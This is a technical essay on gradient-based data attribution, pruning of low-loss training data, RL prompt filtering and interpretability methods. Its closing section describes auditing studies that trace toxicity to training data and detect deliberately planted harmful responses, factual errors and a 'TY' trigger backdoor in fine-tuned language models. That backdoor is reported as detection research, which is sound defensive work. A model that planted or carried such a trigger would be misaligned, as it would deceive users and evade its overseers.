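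Bae and colleagues tested this by training image classifiers on one dataset and then on another. They traced the final models' predictions on test images from the second dataset back to the first. SOURCE predicted the effects of retraining on subsets of the first dataset better than the other methods. Influence functions can't separate the two stages because they treat the data as a single set. They also assume that the final parameters are optimal for all of it, which may be false if the second stage overwrote part of what the model learned in the first. The largest model Bae and colleagues tested had 120 million parameters, so these tests don't show how well SOURCE would trace a large language model's pretraining.

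Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate the derivative exactly, through every training step. They fix the starting parameters and the order of the data to predict how one particular run would have changed. When they removed random sets of 1% of the data and retrained, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual test losses was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for instruction tuning of Gemma-2B, a language model. Earlier methods reached about 0.25 on the first task and did no better than chance on the second.

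MAGIC accounts for an early example's full gradient and how later steps changed its effect. But even an exact derivative describes only the effect of a slight change in the example's weight. In the earlier toy run with two copies of an example and a step size of 10, the first copy raises the margin from 0 to 5 and the second raises it to 5.067. The derivative for the first copy predicts that removing it would lower the final margin by 4.67. The true drop is 0.067, because the second copy would then produce the large step.

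### Errors grow with the distance to the end

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how accurate such methods are at different points in training. They removed an example from a single step, repeated the rest of the run and compared the outcome with the method's estimate. Many methods assume plain gradient descent, but people usually train with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Correcting this mismatch raised the rank correlation for GPT-2 from 0.37 to 0.73 at the highest of three learning rates.

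The remaining error comes mostly from the straight-line approximation at each step. It grows with the learning rate and with the number of training steps that follow the example. In Deng and colleagues' image classifiers, the corrected estimates were nearly perfect late in training and much worse early on. The examples a model learns from first therefore tend to have the least reliable scores.

*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on language models learning arithmetic from scratch. Half of the training text came from the web and half was synthetic arithmetic. The test had 200 problems that required adding and then multiplying, an order that never appeared in training.

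MAGIC's full calculation failed numerically for an 86-million-parameter model trained for 30,518 steps. MAGIC works backward from the end of training, and the derivative it carries grew by 0.4–0.5% per step. Even at 0.4%, the derivative would grow by a factor of about 10⁵³ over the whole run, far more than fp32 can represent, so 44.7% of the scores were not finite numbers. Limiting the size of the derivative made all the scores finite, but their rank correlation with retraining was only 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs. Each correlation was computed from only 12 removed subsets, so neither is distinguishable from chance.

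Short windows worked much better. Lee and colleagues trained from a saved checkpoint for a small number of steps and traced only those steps. The table shows results for the 86-million-parameter model. Each block contains 512 tokens.

| Steps traced | Blocks per step | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 512 | 0.90 to 0.99 |
| 100 | 256 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 200 | 256 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 256 | −0.08 |

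Windows with 64 blocks per step reached only 0.08. Because windows with smaller batches also tended to have more steps, the experiments can't fully separate the two effects. Lee and colleagues also tried a plain dot product of gradients from the checkpoint at the start of the window. It never exceeded 0.21 in the six windows where they tried it, so following the steps helped.

The near-chance result for the full run doesn't contradict Ilyas and Engstrom's high correlations, because their method requires smooth training, in which a small change in the weight of the data changes the derivative only slightly. Lee and colleagues tried to stabilize their full run with stronger damping in the optimizer, but the model then failed to learn arithmetic at all. They also planned to test SOURCE, but it exceeded their 24-hour computing limit before finishing the first segment.

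### What a valid window leaves out

Lee and colleagues placed four 100-step windows at different stages of a 152-million-parameter model's training. In each window they removed 48 random sets of 1% of the blocks and retrained. The typical effect in the table is the standard deviation of the resulting changes in test loss.

| Stage | Problems solved at the start | Test loss | Typical effect of removing 1% | Correlation with retraining |
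|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 0 of 200 | 0.342 | 0.00027 | 0.99 |
| Skill appearing | 17 of 200 | 0.101 | 0.00023 | 0.86 |
| Skill forming | 89 of 200 | 0.0067 | 0.000077 | 0.99 |
| Skill present | 174 of 200 | 0.00055 | 0.0000061 | 0.99 |

Between the first window and the last, the effect of removing data shrank 44-fold and the loss shrank about 600-fold. MAGIC correctly predicted even the tiny effects in the last window, where its scores had a 0.99 correlation with the retraining results. But those scores cover only the effects of new data on a model that had already learned most of the skill, so they can't identify the earlier data that taught the skill.

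Even the earlier windows are short side runs rather than parts of the original run. They use blocks the model had not yet seen and batches eight times as large. Covering a run of 30,518 steps would take about 305 windows of 100 steps. Each would measure effects on the loss at the end of that window, not on the finished model, and linking them would bring back the errors of a long calculation. Changing the random seed, batch size or optimizer also changed the rankings of individual blocks almost completely, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. These tests therefore fall well short of supporting a claim that a particular document taught a model something early in a long run.

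Results for whole types of data were more consistent. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts had unusually strong effects, both helpful and harmful, in several runs. Lee and colleagues also removed all data of each type and continued training from the checkpoint where the skill first appeared. Without worked examples, the models solved none of the 200 problems, compared with an average of 148 after removing the same number of random blocks. But even this test began with a model that could already solve 17 problems, so it shows which data the model still needed at that point, not which data had taught it to solve those 17.

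## Skipping low-loss data in selection and curricula

Developers who choose training data often leave out examples with small gradients. They may be assuming that training on such an example now would teach the model little, which is almost what a small gradient means, or they may be making the separate assumption that a model would turn out just as well without it.

The second claim needs a further condition, which depends on how developers drop the example. If they skip it for the rest of a training run, the model has to retain what it learned without more practice. If they delete it and train a new model, that model has to learn the same thing from the remaining data. A small gradient doesn't show that either condition holds, because it comes from a model that has already learned the example.

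### Gradient norm and error norm

*Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) introduced two scores for deciding which training examples to delete. GraNd is the length of an example's gradient, averaged over networks with different random initializations. EL2N is the average length of the residual. For each network, that length is between 1 − p and √2(1 − p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. Both scores rank confidently predicted examples lowest.

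A short proof supports the first claim. Let g be one training example's gradient and g* the gradient of any other example. Leaving the training example out of a single small step changes the drop in the other example's loss by at most about

η · ‖g*‖ · ‖g‖,

where η is the step size. Paul and colleagues note that it is complicated to extend this argument to many steps, so their case for the second claim rests on retraining.

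In "Deep Learning on a Data Diet", Paul et al. scored images early in training, averaged the scores over ten networks, deleted the lowest-scoring images and trained new networks from scratch. With the EL2N score, which is the L2 norm of the prediction error, they could delete half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy, and a quarter of the harder CIFAR-100 with a drop of at most 1%. When they deleted much more, accuracy fell sharply, and they suspect this was because whole types of image had disappeared from the training set. When they kept 40% of CIFAR-10, the best selection also excluded about 500 of the highest-scoring images, which tended to be atypical or mislabeled.

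A low score after a few passes through the data is some evidence that an image is redundant, because networks that already predict it well probably learned much of what they needed from other images. A low loss at the end of training is weaker evidence, because by then a network may fit even an image unlike any other.

The original paper also reported good results for GraNd at initialization, before any training. *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?* (Kirsch, 2023) found that scoring at initialization did no better than random deletion. In a linear classifier, the gradient's length is the residual's length times the input's length. An untrained network has similar residuals for every image, so the score mostly ranks images by the size of their pixel values. Kirsch traced the original result to a software bug that made the library load the latest checkpoint when the code specified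 checkpoint 0. Paul and colleagues have corrected their paper. GraNd did work in Kirsch's tests after some training, so the useful information comes from what the network has learned.

### Forgetting events

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, count how often a network forgets an example, meaning that it misclassifies an example it got right the last time the example appeared in a batch. After the network first learned them, 31.3% of CIFAR-10 images and 91.7% of MNIST images were never forgotten in any of five runs.

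Toneva and colleagues could remove 30% of CIFAR-10, starting with the least-forgotten images, and retrain with almost no effect on test accuracy. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed images at random.

They also tested whether a network retains easy images without continued training on them. They took 5,000 images that a network had never forgotten and 5,000 that it had forgotten at least once, then trained a new network on the two groups in turn, for 20 epochs at a time. The new network's accuracy on the first group fell only slightly while it trained on the second, but it forgot much more of the second group while it trained on the first. A small gradient was therefore a fairly safe reason to skip or delete these easy images. However, all the images came from the same ten classes, so training on the harder ones could provide much of what the network needed to classify the easy ones.

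### Reducible loss

Ranking examples by loss or gradient length also favors mislabeled data, which the model can't learn except by memorizing it. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, correct for this with RHO-LOSS. They first train a small reference model on separate data. During the main training run, they draw a large batch at random and train only on the examples with the highest reducible loss:

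current model's loss − reference model's loss.

The table compares this score to EL2N for three made-up examples with two possible labels.

| Example | Current p | Reference p | EL2N | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.014 | −0.010 |
| Learnable but not yet learned | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| Mislabeled | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.34 | 0 |

EL2N ranks the mislabeled example first, while reducible loss favors the example the model can still learn. Neither score would select the example the model has already learned.

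On Clothing-1M, a dataset of a million web images, many of them mislabeled, RHO-LOSS matched the accuracy of ordinary training in 18 times fewer steps and reached a final accuracy 2% higher. The step count excludes the computation needed to select the data. *No Train No Gain* (2023) lists three parts of that computation: training the reference model, running it over all the data, and computing the current model's loss on every candidate.

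RHO-LOSS skips examples without deleting them, so if the model forgets a skipped example and the loss on it rises, the method can select it in the next epoch. But Mindermann and colleagues designed the method for web-scale training, which they say often ends before the model has seen half of the data once. In such a run, the skipped example is never offered again, and the model can relearn the material only from similar examples.

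*Rho-1* (Lin, Gou et al., 2024) applies the same idea to individual tokens. The model processes the whole text but trains only on the 60–70% of tokens with the highest excess loss, again defined as the current loss minus a reference model's loss. The reference loss can't be negative, so a token predicted with a probability of 0.99 can have an excess loss of at most about 0.01.

To show why this might help, Lin and colleagues continued training a language model with 1.1 billion parameters on mathematical web pages and tracked its loss on about 320,000 validation tokens. The loss stayed low for 51% of the tokens, fell for 26%, stayed high for 11% and rose for 12%. The tokens whose loss rose show that a low loss doesn't always stay low, even when the model trains on every token.

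Training on the selected tokens raised this model's average score on mathematics benchmarks from 21.6% to 38.1%, and that of a 7-billion-parameter model from 55.8% to 66.2%. These gains don't show that skipping confidently predicted tokens caused them, because the method also skips noisy tokens and its reference model was trained on half a billion tokens of high-quality mathematical text. A variant without this extra text, which selected tokens by the reference model's own loss and uncertainty, gained at most 3.3 points. Lin and colleagues suspect that filtering out noise was the key factor in that variant.

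### When easy examples are worth keeping

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, found that the best examples to keep depend on how much data there is. They analyzed a perceptron, a simple linear classifier, trained on labels from another perceptron, and counted examples closer to the boundary between the two classes as harder. With many examples per parameter, keeping the hardest ones beat random selection. With few, it did worse than random selection, and keeping the easiest ones worked best. A ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 showed the same reversal when they ranked images by EL2N.

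Their explanation is that a model learns the rough shape of the classes from easy examples and refines it with hard ones. A model trained on little data hasn't yet learned the rough shape. This fits their finding that a network pretrained on a large image collection needed only 10% of CIFAR-10 to match the accuracy of fine-tuning on all of it, presumably because it had already learned the basics.

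Deletion was less successful on ImageNet. Most of the scores the researchers tested beat random deletion, but only a few let them remove about 20% of the images without losing accuracy. Every score made the classes more unequal in size, which lowered accuracy until the researchers partly rebalanced the classes. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that deletion by score is generally unsuitable when it leaves 30% of the data or less.

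It is also unclear how well these scores predict the effect of deleting a single example. Sorscher and colleagues found a rank correlation above 0.7 between EL2N and Feldman and Zhang's memorization values on ImageNet, but Paul and colleagues found no correlation on CIFAR-100.

Recent tests on language models are suggestive but don't isolate confidently predicted data. *SLAP* (2026) compares ways of pruning instruction data by loss. All of them did best when they removed half the data, and the paper's explanation is that both easy and hard examples remained. This is plausible, but comparing pruning rates doesn't separate the effect of keeping easy examples from the effect of having more data. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* deleted the 20% of examples with the lowest Data Shapley scores and retrained DistilGPT2, a small language model. Validation loss was consistently lower than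 after deleting a random 20%. But these scores can be negative, so the deleted examples may have included harmful ones as well as ones the model had already learned.

### Language models can lose what they stop practicing

Continued training often uses new material, which may not support old skills the way hard photographs support easy ones. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes a transformer with 2 million parameters that learned to add, reverse, sort and do modular addition, one task after another, and forgot earlier tasks as it learned new ones. Replay eliminated the forgetting. Before each new task, the model generated examples of its earlier tasks, which were mixed into the training data.

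Replay of this kind is a clear counterexample to the step from a small gradient to a small value. If p(x) is the probability that the model generates text x, then the average gradient over its own samples is

Σₓ p(x)·∇(−log p(x)) = −∇ Σₓ p(x) = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Before the new task begins, the generated examples have nothing to teach the model on average. Their gradient becomes useful only when training on the new task changes the model's predictions. The tasks were artificial and the model was tiny, but the identity holds for any language model that generates text by sampling from its own probabilities.

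*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) studied models that had learned to reason from repeated solutions and then lost some of this ability in later training. Replacing 6.25% of each later batch with the model's earlier training texts reduced two measured performance losses by 89% and 46%. When the models learned a procedure that was new to them, repetition harmed them mainly by reducing how much they learned in the first place, and what they learned was fragile with or without repetition.

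Developers can replay old data when the model starts to forget it, rather than constantly. The method in *Replay on Demand* (2026) measures how far the loss on old examples has risen above that of the pretrained model, and replays data in response. This catches an example whose loss was once near zero as soon as the loss starts to rise. But it can detect forgetting only in the kinds of text that the stored examples cover.

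### Prompts that the model always solves

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes several responses to a prompt, and a program checks each answer. A popular algorithm, GRPO, calculates how much better or worse each response did than the others:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation.

The advantage multiplies the gradient of every token in the response. If all the responses to a prompt are correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the prompt adds nothing to the reward gradient.

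This signal drops abruptly to zero when every response is correct, whereas the cross-entropy gradient fades smoothly as the model improves. If k of G responses are correct, the absolute advantages add up to 2√(k(G − k)). For 16 responses, the total is 16 when half are correct, 7.7 when 15 are, and zero when all are.

A group in which every response is wrong has zero advantages too. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model with about 1 billion parameters initially answered 0.08% of school mathematics questions correctly with one prompt format. At that rate, 99.4% of groups of eight responses contain no correct answer. In reinforcement learning, a zero gradient can therefore mean that the model always succeeds or that it almost never does.

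#### Filtering them out

*DAPO* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics and found that a growing share of prompts had only correct responses. These prompts provided no gradient, so the batch gradient became smaller and noisier. The paper's dynamic sampling method discards every prompt whose responses are all correct or all wrong and draws new prompts until the batch is full. Adding this filter to the paper's other changes raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50.

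This supports the first claim, that such prompts are a poor use of the next training step, but it doesn't show that the model kept its ability to solve them. The same training recipe also removed GRPO's KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting from its starting point and can supply a gradient even when all the advantages are zero.

The filter doesn't always help. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), it improved the quantity that training maximizes but not accuracy on the task, and it required more computation. The paper's explanation is that the filter may remove all the correct responses to a prompt and leave only worse ones. This can't happen under the rule in *DAPO*, which removes whole prompts.

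#### Recovering a signal

Other methods try to get a signal from these prompts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes DAPO for discarding very easy and very hard prompts, and instead varies the number of responses it samples for each prompt. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the randomness of sampling based on a prompt's history, so that responses to that prompt differ again.

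*Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang et al., 2026) presents ReMind, a method that returns to solved prompts later. ReMind puts some of the prompts with only correct responses in a queue. Every fifth step, it fills up to 10% of the batch from this queue, and the model writes new responses. If one of these is wrong, the prompt provides a gradient again and goes back in the queue. The repeated prompts make up only about 2% of all training prompts.

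The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks of reasoning about images and text, all for the same 8-billion-parameter model. MCPO is meant to keep solved prompts stable during training, and RL-ZVP gives a learning signal to groups whose rewards are all equal.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.25 |
| DAPO | 61.02 |
| MCPO | 61.30 |
| RL-ZVP | 61.89 |
| GRPO with ReMind | 64.06 |
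| DAPO with ReMind | 64.46 |

Qin and colleagues report that 269 of 1,275 reviews (21%) contained both correct and incorrect responses, and they interpret these mixed results as partial forgetting. But this could happen without forgetting. If the model solves a prompt 97% of the time, all the responses in a group of eight are correct 78% of the time, and the next group has a 22% chance of containing an error.

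A controlled comparison by Qin and colleagues is more convincing. Starting from one checkpoint, they reviewed the same solved prompts either immediately or after a delay of 5 to 40 steps. Immediate review kept more of them solved, and its advantage grew with the delay. Comparing the same prompts at the same training step removes most of the problem with chance errors.

#### Gains on hard problems, losses on easy ones

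Other studies find that models stop solving problems they once could. *RLoop* (2025) compares checkpoints and shows that the model kept solving new validation problems while failing on others it had solved before, which helps explain why overall accuracy stopped improving. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), replaying successful responses helped preserve the range of problems the model could solve given many attempts.

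However, *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that training only on easy problems lowered the share of problems a model solved at least once in 128 attempts. Training only on hard problems raised this share, but the model gradually forgot easy problems as training continued. Gains on hard problems could mask this loss in a single average.

### Training on a minority of tokens

Even when a response has a nonzero advantage, most of its tokens may have small gradients. The gradient at the logits is the advantage times the residual, so, like the cross-entropy gradient, it is small when the model gives the token a high probability.

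Wang and colleagues measured how uncertain Qwen3-8B was about each token, and trained models by computing the loss on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. For the Qwen3 base models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, this worked better than training on all tokens. They conclude that these tokens drive most of the improvement in reasoning and that the others contribute little or even hinder it. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) likewise finds that learning concentrates on a small set of tokens with high entropy and large gradients.

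Part of this result is expected, because the model was almost certain about roughly half of the tokens in Wang and colleagues' sample, so dropping them could hardly change an update. Dropping roughly another 30%, with somewhat larger gradients, also did no harm, which is more informative. The dropped tokens remained in the text that the model read and wrote, so the result isn't evidence that developers could delete them.

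Researchers disagree about whether entropy identifies the right tokens. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) compares the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy to the 1% with the lowest probability. The high-entropy tokens are mostly formatting symbols and routine terms such as "times", while the low-probability tokens include words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which often mark a change in the reasoning. The groups differ because entropy describes the whole prediction, while the confidence factor depends on the token the model chose.

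*Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) warns that selecting tokens by probability can make training unstable if it puts too much emphasis on improbable ones. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports that average token entropy doesn't reliably predict which training method produces the best reasoning, and that failed responses have higher token entropy than successful ones. High entropy may therefore sometimes reflect confusion rather than a useful choice between alternatives. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) keeps the premise that a minority of tokens matters most, but replaces the 20% cutoff with gradual weights that reduce the influence of confident tokens without removing them.

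### A test before dropping data

Developers can test a selection rule by comparing three training sets: all the data, the data without the lowest-gradient 20%, and the data without a random 20%. The random set is essential because much training data is redundant. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a model trained on about 600 problems did about as well as one trained on 17,000. A selection rule can therefore appear to work when removing the same amount of data at random would have worked as well.

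Each run should start from the same checkpoint to test whether the model can skip the data from now on, or from scratch to test whether a new model needs the data. Either way, the runs should have the same number of steps and several random seeds. The two reduced datasets should contain the same number of tokens and similar proportions of each subject or class, so that differences in makeup don't determine the result.

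Developers then need to measure both performance on the new material and retention in each run. They can measure retention on text and problems that the starting model already handled well. For text, they can track how far the loss rises above its starting value. For problems, they should choose the set using one group of the starting model's responses and measure the starting success rate with a separate group. Otherwise, problems that the model solved by luck will look forgotten later. If training starts from scratch, there is nothing to retain, but the same easy problems show whether the new model learned the basics.

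If dropping low-gradient data is no better than dropping random data, the gradient score isn't useful for this purpose. If dropping it improves new learning without hurting retention, the data is safe to drop for the tasks tested. If new learning improves but retention suffers, the developers can repeat the run with a small part of the dropped data mixed back in. Reviews making up 2% of prompts were enough for ReMind's gains, and raising the share to 4% or 10% didn't improve results further.

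## Tools for inspecting and auditing trained models

Gradients can also help explain a trained model's output. Researchers take the gradient of the output with respect to the inputs, such as the pixels of an image, or the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes. They treat those with the largest gradients as the most important. This method goes wrong when the output depends on an input or activation but no longer responds to small changes in it.

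### Flat after a steep rise

The function f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x) is a simple example of this saturation. Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034. Multiplying that slope by the distance moved gives an estimated change of 0.034, almost 30 times too small.

In a classifier, some of the flatness comes from the choice of output to differentiate. The gradient of the loss contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the model's confidence, and the gradient of the probability contains p(1 − p). Both factors shrink near certainty, but they are the same for every pixel, so they can't change which pixels stand out within an image. The gradient of the logit margin has neither factor but can still be misleading because layers inside the network also saturate.

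*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) shows that large gradients can fall on pixels that a confident prediction doesn't depend on. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave one photograph a 0.9938 probability of showing a reflex camera, yet most of the pixels with large gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the probability rose to 0.9966.

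Sundararajan and colleagues took 30 random images and raised the brightness of each in steps from black to normal. For most images, the probability of the top class leveled off at about a fifth of normal brightness. The scores before softmax leveled off too, as did the activations in intermediate layers, so measuring a logit instead of a probability doesn't avoid saturation. Even images with a final probability well below 1 showed saturation. The researchers suspect that important features have large gradients early in training and saturate only after the network has learned them.

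Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a path instead of reading it at one point. The path starts at a baseline x′, such as a black image, and runs in a straight line to the real input x. The score of pixel i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the path,

where F is the output. The scores of all the pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), so they account for the whole change in the output. For the function above, the exact average gives 0.993. An average over a few points is less accurate: the slopes at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 give 0.58, and fifty evenly spaced points give 0.94.

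On 150 random images, blacking out the pixels with the highest integrated gradients lowered the network's score more than blacking out those with the highest ordinary gradients. The researchers warn that the altered images look unnatural, which could itself lower the score.

The result also depends on the baseline. With a black image as the baseline, a black pixel always scores zero, even if it is part of the object. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method of this kind makes assumptions, and that studies should report the baseline and path they used. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

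### Estimating what a replaced activation would do

Activation patching measures a component's importance by changing its activation. For example, researchers run a language model on a prompt that gives the city as Barcelona and asks for the country, then run it again with one component's activation replaced by its value from a matching prompt about Beijing. If the probability of "Spain" drops, the component contributed to that answer.

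Each swap needs its own run, which quickly becomes too expensive. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced in 2022, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated change in loss = (new activation − old activation) · gradient at the old activation.

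The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly between the two activations. This often fails in attention layers, which compare one token's query vector with other tokens' key vectors and use softmax to turn the results into weights. If only one key changes, its weight a follows an S-shaped curve with slope a(1 − a), the same expression as for a confident prediction.

Suppose a key's score is 8 above the combined score of the other keys, giving it a weight of 0.9997, and the swap lowers this margin to −2. The weight falls by 0.88, but the slope at the starting point predicts a fall of 0.003, about 260 times too small. A key that controls where the model attends can therefore seem irrelevant.

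Kramár and colleagues correct this by recalculating the attention weights with the new query or key and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. In the Barcelona example with Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model, the correction eliminated many of the false negatives among attention components.

Estimates can also be near zero when nothing is saturated. A component may affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these effects can nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% lowers the estimated total to 0.01. Kramár and colleagues disrupt the cancellation by recomputing the gradient once for each layer with that layer's contribution set to zero, then averaging the absolute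 values of the estimates.

Neither correction removes the confidence factor, 1 − p, because the researchers measured the negative log probability of the correct token. They also chose the Barcelona and Beijing prompts so that even their smallest model had a low loss on both. The factor does little harm on one pair of prompts, because it is the same in every component's estimate.

The factor matters more when people average effects over many prompts. If a swap lowers the logit margin from 9.21 to −1, the loss rises by 1.3, but the gradient estimate of that rise is 0.001, even if the margin responds linearly. Prompts that the model answers confidently therefore add almost nothing to the estimated average effect, although they count fully in the true average.

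Kramár and colleagues also provide a check for missed components. They set aside the components with the highest estimates, swap random subsets of the rest, and compare the average effect of subsets with and without each component. A statistical test then gives an upper limit, at 99% confidence for instance, on the largest effect they could have missed. The test assumes that the effects of different components roughly add up, but it doesn't depend on the gradient.

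### Why the KL divergence has no slope at the start

Many researchers measure a component's importance by the KL divergence between the modified model's predictions and the original ones, because this works for any task. Attribution patching can't use this measure because it relies on the gradient at the unmodified model, which is zero. The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical and positive otherwise, so it is at its minimum when the model is unmodified. Any nonzero gradient that software returns there is rounding error from softmax cancellation.

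The gradient estimate of the divergence is zero at every level of confidence. Suppose a model with two possible answers gives one of them a probability of 0.9, and swapping an activation lowers that answer's logit margin by 4. Its probability falls to 0.14 and the divergence is 1.45, but the estimate is zero for this component and for every other.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, avoid the problem by averaging gradients over five blends of the original input and the altered one, the last of which is the original input itself. With the KL divergence, the gradient at that point is zero, so only the other four contribute to the average.

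They tested this on GPT-2 small, a language model with 32,491 connections between its components. For each of six tasks, they kept the most important connections and replaced the activations on all the others with activations from the altered input. A selection is faithful if the model still performs the task almost as well as before.

Path averaging helped most on two tasks. For matching a verb to its subject, selections based on a single gradient failed completely until they included 1,000 connections, which did not happen with the other methods. For naming the category a word belongs to, path averaging with the KL divergence produced a fully faithful selection of 2,000 connections, while the single gradient's selection was about half as faithful. On a task of working out which of two people receives an object, both gradient methods stalled at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used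 the logit difference as their metric, while actual activation patching quickly exceeded 0.8.

Path averaging agreed better with real patching than the single gradient did on roughly the 50 most important connections, but the single gradient's ranking was closer to that of real patching over the full list. These results support using path averaging to find important connections, but not to conclude that a low-scoring connection is unimportant.

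### Comparing outputs to measure

If the confidence factor were the main problem, measuring a difference in logits should work much better than measuring cross-entropy. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compares these and other choices, but not for a gradient taken at a single point. Its method learns a score for each component through training. Each training step picks a random number of components to keep, partly replaces the activations of the rest, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer.

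The table gives averages over ten tasks. Soft accuracy is a smooth measure of whether the correct answer's logit is higher than the alternative's. The faithfulness score measures how much of the original logit difference the kept components preserve, and compactness measures how few components are needed to keep the correct answer ahead.

| Loss used in training | Faithfulness score | Compactness |
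|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 1.67 | 0.52 |
| Cross-entropy | 1.26 | 0.52 |
| Soft accuracy | 1.19 | 0.53 |
| KL divergence | 0.98 | 0.52 |

Logit difference does better only on the score that is itself based on logit differences, and the choice hardly affects compactness. A likely reason is that training mostly uses models with many replaced activations. These models are less certain of the answer, so the confidence factor is seldom tiny. Arora and colleagues prove that, with plain gradient descent, the first step of their training is on average a form of integrated gradients.

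Another of their experiments shows that choosing a good output isn't enough. They used the logit difference to rank attention heads and whole MLP blocks (the layers between attention layers) in Llama 3.1 8B on four arithmetic tasks. Gradients at a single point had a compactness of 0.02 on all four tasks, no better than a random ranking, while integrated gradients scored between 0.47 and 0.52. The logit difference has no confidence factor, so the failure must come from inside the network. When they ranked individual MLP neurons instead, the single-point gradients improved to between 0.27 and 0.38. This fits the view that a straight line approximates small components better than large ones.

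### Tracing toxic output to training data

Auditors also want to know which training data caused an unwanted behavior. In *IF-Guide*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues tested whether influence functions could find the data that makes a language model toxic. They trained Pythia-160M on a billion tokens of web text, averaged the gradients of many toxic completions, and used EK-FAC to score every training example against this average. They then removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained the model from scratch.

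Removing up to 10% of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33%, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose by 21%. The top-scoring documents often contained influential but harmless tokens, such as punctuation and the word "the".

Coalson and colleagues made three changes. They subtracted the average gradient of harmless completions from that of toxic ones, which cancels what the two share. They scored each token separately, so that a short toxic passage could stand out in a long document. They also trained the model to give the selected tokens a low probability instead of deleting them from the data. With at most 2% of tokens selected, one of their toxicity measures fell from 0.557 to 0.101, while perplexity rose only from 25.8 to 26.8. Filtering the data with a toxicity classifier gave 0.339 on the same toxicity measure.

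This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show how much better the new scores are, because the training penalty changed at the same time. Pushing down the probability of toxic tokens is a much stronger intervention than leaving them out.

The low-loss penalty probably wasn't the main reason the standard scores failed. The model's perplexity of 25.8 means it gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 0.04, so it was far from certain about most text. The toxic completions came from a benchmark because the model's own were too rarely toxic to use, and the model may not have predicted the benchmark completions confidently either. The removal test ranks examples by influence alone, so it can't show whether the toxic passages the model had learned best were the ones the scores missed. Scoring tokens separately wouldn't help find such passages, because each token's score still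 contains its own factor of 1 − p.

### Tracing behavior through representations

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, planted the data they wanted to find. The same four researchers had earlier found influence functions unreliable on language models. This time they fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on harmless instructions mixed with one of several kinds of bad data:

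- 250 harmful responses among 5,000 examples
- 250 examples of a backdoor, in which the prefix "TY" changes the sentiment of the response, among 5,000
- 100 examples with a factual error, such as giving the symbol for silver as Na, among 1,000

Their method represents each example with two vectors from one layer of the model: the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at the first token of the response. It joins the two vectors and ranks training examples by their cosine similarity to the response under investigation.

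The table shows the share of planted examples among the 100 highest-ranked for Llama 2 7B. LESS compares gradients by cosine similarity.

| Method | Harmful responses | Backdoor | Error about silver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Influence functions | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| TracIn | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| LESS | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Representation gradients | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

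The planted data clearly caused the behavior, since the backdoor worked at least 99% of the time in the models trained on that data and never in models trained on clean data. Even so, the parameter-gradient methods did little better than chance at finding the backdoor examples.

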